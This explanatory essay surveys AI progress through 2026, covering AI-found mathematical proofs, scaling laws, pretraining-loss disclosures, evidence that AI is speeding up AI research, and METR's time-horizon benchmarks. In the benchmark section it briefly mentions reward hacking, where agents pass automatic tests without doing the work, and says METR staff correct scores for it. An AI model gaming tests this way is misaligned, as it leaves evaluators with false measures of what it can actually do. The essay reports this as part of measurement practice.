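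Search matters because a checker can turn a rare success into a dependable one. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand produces a correct proof. A user who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. With 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

and the checker picks out the winner. Singling out a one-in-a-thousand attempt takes about ten bits of information, and those bits come from the checker instead of the training text. (Real attempts are not fully independent, and if the chance of success is zero, no amount of repetition helps.)

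In September, OpenAI ran a large-scale search in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found that the equations can break down, which settled another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Quanta Magazine reported. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October results, so it is only an inference that the company trained it the way DeepMind describes.

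### Old ideas in new combinations

Sceptics can reply that the proofs rearrange what mathematicians had already written. Several experts have complained about this, though mostly about credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One of the two improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, argues that OpenAI effectively plagiarised his research in that result. OpenAI first said that none of the ten problems had seen progress for at least a decade, and later corrected the wording.

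In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the theoretical computer scientist Henry Yuen gives a precise account of what recombination involves. He writes that the model's proof starts where his own paper left off, then gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew collectively.

This supports the complaints about credit, but not the view that these models only summarise. Yuen's paper and the other techniques were all in print, but nobody had combined them. If everything that follows from correctly combining existing texts counts as summary, then most human mathematics is summary too.

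A weaker form of the objection still holds, because people posed nearly all the questions that models answered in 2026, and it is much less clear whether models can choose good questions. Anthropic's first result on the Riemann hypothesis, in August, is a partial exception. An employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it extended earlier mathematicians' ideas to prove something else about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product of the request.

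### Fields without an answer key

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, and models do poorly on some tasks that call for judgment. The October release suggests that weaker checking lets errors through. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and soon withdrew three because of a sign error. Those three belonged to a group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is still a low rate, given that many of the manuscripts had no Lean proof and eight out of ten proofs in the February test failed. The comparison is biased in the later model's favor, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and experts have had only weeks to look for errors. Mowshowitz notes that the model spent much of its reasoning on checking its own work, so some of its reliability may carry over to fields without an automatic checker, though how much is not yet known.

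### Failures that nobody reports

In August OpenAI said that each of its ten solutions had cost about $2,000 to find. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the model had failed on other major problems. In October the company reported that it had posed about 4,000 problems, and the published results form 372 families of related papers. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9 per cent, though OpenAI published only results that it judged significant.

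Failures affect how much a discovery costs and how far people can rely on a model. They matter less to whether models can make discoveries at all, because a model that could only summarise should have solved none of the 4,000 problems.

They also make it harder to judge progress from one model to the next. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argued that the May disproof lacked controls. OpenAI had probably tried many Erdős problems before solving one, and nobody had shown that older models would have failed on it. A mathematician then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which is publicly available. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, a study in the journal PNAS later found that the model could reproduce it unaided in eight attempts. The result is still new, but it is weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability. *About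 FrontierMath* describes a fairer test built by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs each leading model four times on every problem in a fixed list of open problems and records which ones the models solve.

### Whether discovery has sped up

Even striking individual results do not show that people and machines together are making discoveries faster. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected every public count of discoveries they could find and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. They used AI agents to gather the data and warn that it probably still contains mistakes.

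The clearest change is in cybersecurity. A security hole in a program isn't described anywhere until somebody finds it, and a working attack proves it exists.

| Newly disclosed security holes | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

AI is credited in most of the extra vulnerability reports for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software. At Microsoft, it is credited in only 26 of the 1,927, so much of that rise may come from people searching harder, perhaps because they fear attackers who use AI. Not all the vulnerabilities are serious, either. One database recorded 45 per cent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers had used.

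METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on the server did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. A stricter measure is progress on old lists of famous open problems. By August, AI had helped to solve only three problems from the lists METR examined.

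The seven series on algorithms showed no clear acceleration. One tracks the chess program Stockfish, which kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Another tracks a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to which AI had made five modest contributions.

Part of METR's evidence went out of date within weeks. In August, METR listed six Millennium Prize Problems as open, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis proofs. Its chart of the matrix multiplication exponent showed no acceleration, but the exponent fell from 2.371 to 2.25 in October.

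The other algorithm series remain a puzzle. They all have automatic scores, but the speed contests have not moved as sharply as the vulnerability counts, so easy checking does not seem to be enough. METR suggests several possible reasons. People have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities (Anthropic alone is donating up to $100 million of model use), and some problems may suit models better than others. Companies may also be keeping their best algorithms to themselves. Aaronson wrote in November that he was virtually certain that AI laboratories held unpublished results that would break some codes now in use, though he did not know what they were, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían el cifrado de internet* (2026).

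## What drives gains in capability, and whether they were running out

Several times between 2022 and 2025, writers claimed that language models had stopped improving or were about to. Most of these claims concerned pretraining and relied on a scaling law, the same regularity that had persuaded AI companies to build ever larger models.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and nine colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and compared the pretraining loss of each with its compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. Loss fell as a small power of compute:

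L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Optimists and sceptics can both cite this formula. It fitted models of so many sizes that a developer could train a few small ones, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But under the formula, each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the one before. The scaling laws included diminishing returns from the start, so reports of them don't show that the laws no longer hold. The formula also doesn't predict the loss at which a model will start to write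 working programs or prove theorems.

Kaplan's formula has no lower limit, although nobody can predict every word that a writer will choose. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a limit in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large network and an endless supply of text. For their web text, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats, A at 406.4 and B at 410.7. Chinchilla's own size and two larger ones then give:

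| Weights | Training tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.201 | 1.891 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |

Going from Chinchilla to the largest model takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the total loss by only 6 per cent, whereas Kaplan's formula gives 21 per cent. But that 6 per cent is half of the error that any model could still remove, so a small fall in loss can represent a lot of learning when the loss is already close to its minimum.

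Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected a mistake by Kaplan's group, which had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger networks. Hoffmann's group found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the network. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake survived until 2022 partly because it mattered little until training runs became huge.

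Better methods can lower the loss without more compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a result that takes 1,000 chips one year takes about 350 the next. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

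### Data, money and power

In the middle row of the table above, the developer has run out of text. Ten times as many weights lower the loss by only 2 per cent, because a bigger network does not reduce the term that depends on D. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, since there is only one internet. Developers can buy private data, clean what they have, or train on text that models wrote, but none of these can be scaled up as easily as the number of chips.

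Money runs out in the same way. If a training run costs $100 million, three more tenfold steps bring the price to $100 billion.

Chips and electricity were the tighter limit in practice, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A run of 10^27 operations, roughly fifty times as large, would take at least 200,000 newer chips. An Epoch AI researcher put OpenAI's entire stock at around 500,000, and the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. With cooling, each newer chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 200,000 need about 280 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Data centres that size take years to build. Meanwhile, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and *Transformer* describes the result as a pause in pretraining's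 growth rather than a halt.

### The "wall" from 2022 to 2025

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. He argued that scaling laws are observations, unlike the law of gravity, and might stop holding. He also argued that the quantities that improved with scale did not capture comprehension, and that progress needed a hybrid of neural networks and older, rule-based AI. The forecast in the title was wrong, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than its predecessors. His point about measurement has held up better, since even developers who rely on loss can't derive a model's abilities from it.

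In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December (quoted in Willison, 2024). He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but thought scaling had hit a wall only "in a very narrow sense", because developers could now also scale the compute a model uses while answering.

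OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost far more to use than earlier models and did worse than the company's smaller reasoning models on many tests. GPT-5 followed in August. Users had waited more than two years for an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and many thought GPT-5 was a modest upgrade. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". By then, much of the press accepted the claim that AI had stopped improving much.

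### What OpenAI's loss record shows

Outsiders could not check these claims, because companies kept their pretraining losses secret. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They give the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of its base models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own software, which the models had not seen in training. Kaplan answered on 4 December with a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. He compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists several of the pairs:

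| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Model behind the 2026 mathematics results | about 0.76 | |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, predicting a token was on average as hard for GPT-3.5 as choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. For the 2026 model, the number is 2.1.

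OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved for almost three years, with GPT-4.5 the one clear exception. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, is close to GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart, and that the steep fall begins with GPT-5.3. So the 2024 reports described a real pause in pretraining gains, at least at OpenAI.

Capability kept rising during the pause. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored 130, 133 and 140, even though their losses were also nearly identical. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Progress would have seemed to slow if judged by the biggest new base model, but to speed up if judged by the reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities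 progress has sped up* reports that the best index score of any company grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said at GPT-4.5's release that the model had used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. If so, a tenfold increase cut the loss by about 4 per cent, well short of the 11 per cent in Kaplan's formula but close to what Hoffmann's gives for a model of Chinchilla's size. The comparison is rough, because the two formulas describe web text and OpenAI's figures describe code. At that rate, the 2026 fall from 0.876 to 0.76 would have taken more than three further tenfold increases if it had come from compute alone. No company had nearly enough chips for that, so most of the fall must have come from better methods or better data.

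### How far to trust the steep part of the curve

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

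The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier line includes the pause. The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026, and the recent rate is between two and three times that. The recent rate is also based on less than a year of releases.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the kink has an ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it overcame the obstacles, it could apply everything it had learned and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. gw considers this the default hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki credits the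 2026 fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. If this is right, the rate should ease once OpenAI has used up the backlog, unless something else replaces it.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which complicates the comparison. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut the same file into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the file just as well. For example, a file that takes 1,000 tokens at a loss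 of 0.90 would have a loss of 0.947 if the same total error were spread over 950 tokens. The change could have hidden some progress around 2024, but it can't explain the flat stretch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 or the drop that followed, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The choice of test text matters too. Pachocki warns that results on code are a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. By the same reasoning, a developer could lower a model's loss on code by adding more code to the training data, without making the model better at everything else. Figures on ordinary prose would help settle the matter.

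Pachocki lists further limits of loss as a measure. Companies use different test sets and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because OpenAI lent it the test set and both companies use the same tokenizer. Loss also doesn't measure performance on any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on this code, and as models approach it the curve will flatten even if their abilities are growing quickly, so a future pause in the loss's decline will be ambiguous in a way the last one was not.

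More broadly, he claims that lower loss causes new abilities to appear. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and they began to produce major results once the company moved to the model with a loss of 0.76. He expects further abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which. The timing is some evidence for his claim, but it is weak because post-training and search were also improving in the same period, as Mowshowitz notes.

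### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-off gain

If reinforcement learning sustained progress through the pause, it matters whether it can do so again. Pachocki says that pretraining creates abilities and reinforcement learning elicits those already latent in the model. On that view, reinforcement learning can improve a base model only until it has drawn out all of its latent abilities. Kaplan's comparison of models with equal loss fits this account, but it fits equally well with the view that reinforcement learning adds new abilities, as AlphaProof's practice against a proof checker did.

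A simpler argument for a one-off gain is that reinforcement learning started as a small share of total compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total only from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. A company can therefore scale up reinforcement learning very fast for a year or two, and then only as fast as its whole budget grows.

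*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* applies this reasoning to 2025. It estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. If the boost then ended, models would stay less than a year ahead of the long-run trend in the length of tasks they can complete.

Later data fit that forecast less well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous researcher's running series with entries from November 2026, describes OpenAI's index scores as rising at one steady rate before reasoning models and at about twice that rate afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a jump followed by a faster trend in three of the four measures it examined. The shift to reasoning models may have been a one-time change, but the faster rate of progress continued after it. How long that rate would have lasted without better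 pretraining is unknown, because pretraining began to improve again in 2026.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at problems like these. Progress that depends on automatic scoring will be fastest where scoring is easy, so an index made mostly of easily scored tests can exaggerate the general trend.

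Longer reasoning raises a different concern, because it adds to the cost of every answer. If models handle harder tasks only by spending ever more compute on each, the gains will become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view in its title. A comment under it proposes checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. If it doesn't, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays level or falls.

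### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Pachocki thinks the next burst of progress could come from AI itself. Models good enough to find new mathematics may also find better ways to pretrain, which would produce better models, and he considers an avalanche of such advances conceivable as early as 2027. METR has made the most thorough search for signs that this has begun. It studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, training data and about 15 staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

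Its main measurement compares the slope of Anthropic's capability index before and after October 2025. The index has since risen 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The measurement includes models that the company had not released. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

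The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. That fits Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is under five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. People still direct the research and use models mostly as assistants.

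Some of the evidence is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because people answer such polls quickly and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company.

Code output is easier to count, and Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that if AI made code much faster to write and extra code were very valuable, researchers would have produced even more than that. So either AI speeds up coding by a factor of at least 23 and researchers spend most of the time saved on other work, or the speed-up is smaller and extra code is worth more. Kwa concludes that a more than twofold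 gain for the individual researcher is plausible under standard economic assumptions. A company's progress also depends on experiments, which faster coding does not shorten.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a road map. Readers have to take METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI largely on trust. METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

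nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that needs no secret data. OpenAI's scores sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers for that, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024. They show a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have made the same move a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That leaves some acceleration to explain, but less of it.

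The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that greater inputs explain much of the speed-up. A laboratory that hires more researchers and gives them more chips for experiments should make more discoveries a year, whether or not it uses AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since training runs are only part of a laboratory's spending. The distinction resembles the one between labour productivity and total factor productivity. Progress can double because each researcher and chip achieves more, or because there are more of them, and only the first kind of gain can compound without ever larger budgets.

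Google DeepMind's experience supports the sceptics. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building new models had been a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may cover different months or rest on different standards for what counts as a speed-up.

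The next year of scores should help to distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, its index should keep rising at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing more of the research with each generation, the rate should keep increasing, and companies that already sped up after adopting large-scale reinforcement learning should speed up again.

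## What the benchmark trends show

Arguments about whether AI is still improving rely mostly on test scores, and the most quoted is METR's time horizon. It measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of whether the result is right. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, so one slow worker affects the result less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses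 estimates, mostly from experts.

METR then puts the model into a harness and lets the agent attempt every task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Staff check suspicious runs and correct the scores for any reward hacking, in which an agent passes the automatic test without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR assumes that the decline follows a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are then

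odds = (h ÷ t)^b

where t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of h and b that best match the agent's results. When t equals h the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1, so that each doubling of length halves the odds:

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
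|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

If each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success, an 8-hour horizon at 50 per cent is a 2-hour horizon at 80 per cent. Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The two horizons differ by a factor of eleven instead of four, so each doubling of length cut the model's odds by only about a third. A flat curve also makes the 50 per cent point hard to locate, because a few extra successes can move it by hours.

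The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### A steeper trend on new tasks

METR's original paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is growth of

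2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its time-horizon benchmark, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, it estimated that the time horizon doubles every 131 days, or grows about 6.9-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval is 107 to 161 days, or 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold growth a year.

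The old version of the task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, so some of the faster growth came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimated time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for one version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5, which makes the trend line steeper. METR considers the new tasks better on the whole, but it thinks they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and treats the change in trend as a natural result of altering the pool.

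The results also depend on the software that runs the tests. METR switched to different software at the same time, and on the old tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 while o3's fell from 94 to 78, so differences of that size between two models mean very little.

The table gives METR's version 1.1 estimates from January, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the figures in Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

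| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, and Lee puts GPT-5 at 3 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR had urged readers to take the warnings about noise literally.

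### Saturation

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs some tasks that an agent usually completes and others that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained to set an upper limit on its horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

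This is saturation, and it affects every fixed test. The same logistic curve shows why. Imagine three models, each better than the last by the same amount of underlying ability, and two benchmarks, one easy and one hard:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 5% |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | 98% | 73% |

The models improved by equal steps, but the benchmarks make progress look uneven. It appears to slow sharply on the easy benchmark, where the gain falls from 38 points to 10, and to double on the hard one.

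Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in more than a hundred fields, have risen most of the way to the maximum in under two years. Its makers meant it to outlast other tests, and their paper of early 2025 recorded a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. By October 2025 the best systems answered about 25 per cent, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools and the early ones did not, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. The exam can still tell leading models apart, but their scores will soon bunch together near the top, so flat scores in 2027 would not be evidence of a capability plateau.

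Evaluators can always write harder questions, but doing so is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that extending METR's suite by 50 tasks of 32 hours each would cost upwards of a million dollars in skilled labour, since having two specialists attempt every task takes 3,200 hours. METR had already economised in version 1.1, timing people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimating the rest.

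### The November 2026 update

METR published its answer to the ceiling on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the evaluation with tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, and with more open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A working week is about 40 hours, but given how wide METR's intervals have been for leading models, 20 hours or 80 would hardly be a surprise. The length of task is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which makes growth

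2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times a year

Most of the apparent threefold acceleration from the original 3.3 times a year predates the update. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the interval METR gave in January for models since 2023. The seven-month doubling time also averages over the slow years from 2019 to 2022, so the two rates cover different periods as well as different tasks.

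*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, predicted that growth would fall back to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute. The update showed no such drop as of November.

Kinniment and colleagues also set tasks that call for judgment, which the older suite excluded almost by definition because a program had to be able to score every answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people in another task, which was to score philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had long argued that open-ended work would lag, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

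These results seriously qualify the working-week figure. An evaluation designer who spends a week on a proposal that nobody can use has not done a week's work. However, the results don't show how far behind the models are, because a design with one fatal flaw counts as useless, just as a design with no merit does. One round of testing also can't show whether the models' judgment is improving, or how fast.

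### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single suite saturates, but a chain of overlapping suites need not. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this fact. It borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which reverses the reasoning of the table of three models above. Instead of starting from ability and predicting scores, it starts from scores and infers ability. In the version that Epoch AI uses for its own composite tests, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

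p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all the values together. Even if an old model and a new one were never given the same test, all three can be placed on one scale, with arbitrary units, if a model released between them was tested on both of theirs.

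The index tracks the time horizon fairly closely. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is close to METR's figure of a working week but does not independently confirm it, because the conversion was calibrated on METR's data.

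The index was one of four measures that Epoch AI tested in April 2026. The others were WeirdML, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and a composite of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI found faster progress on all of them except WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early results, checked the curve's forecasts for the following six months, added another data point and repeated the process.

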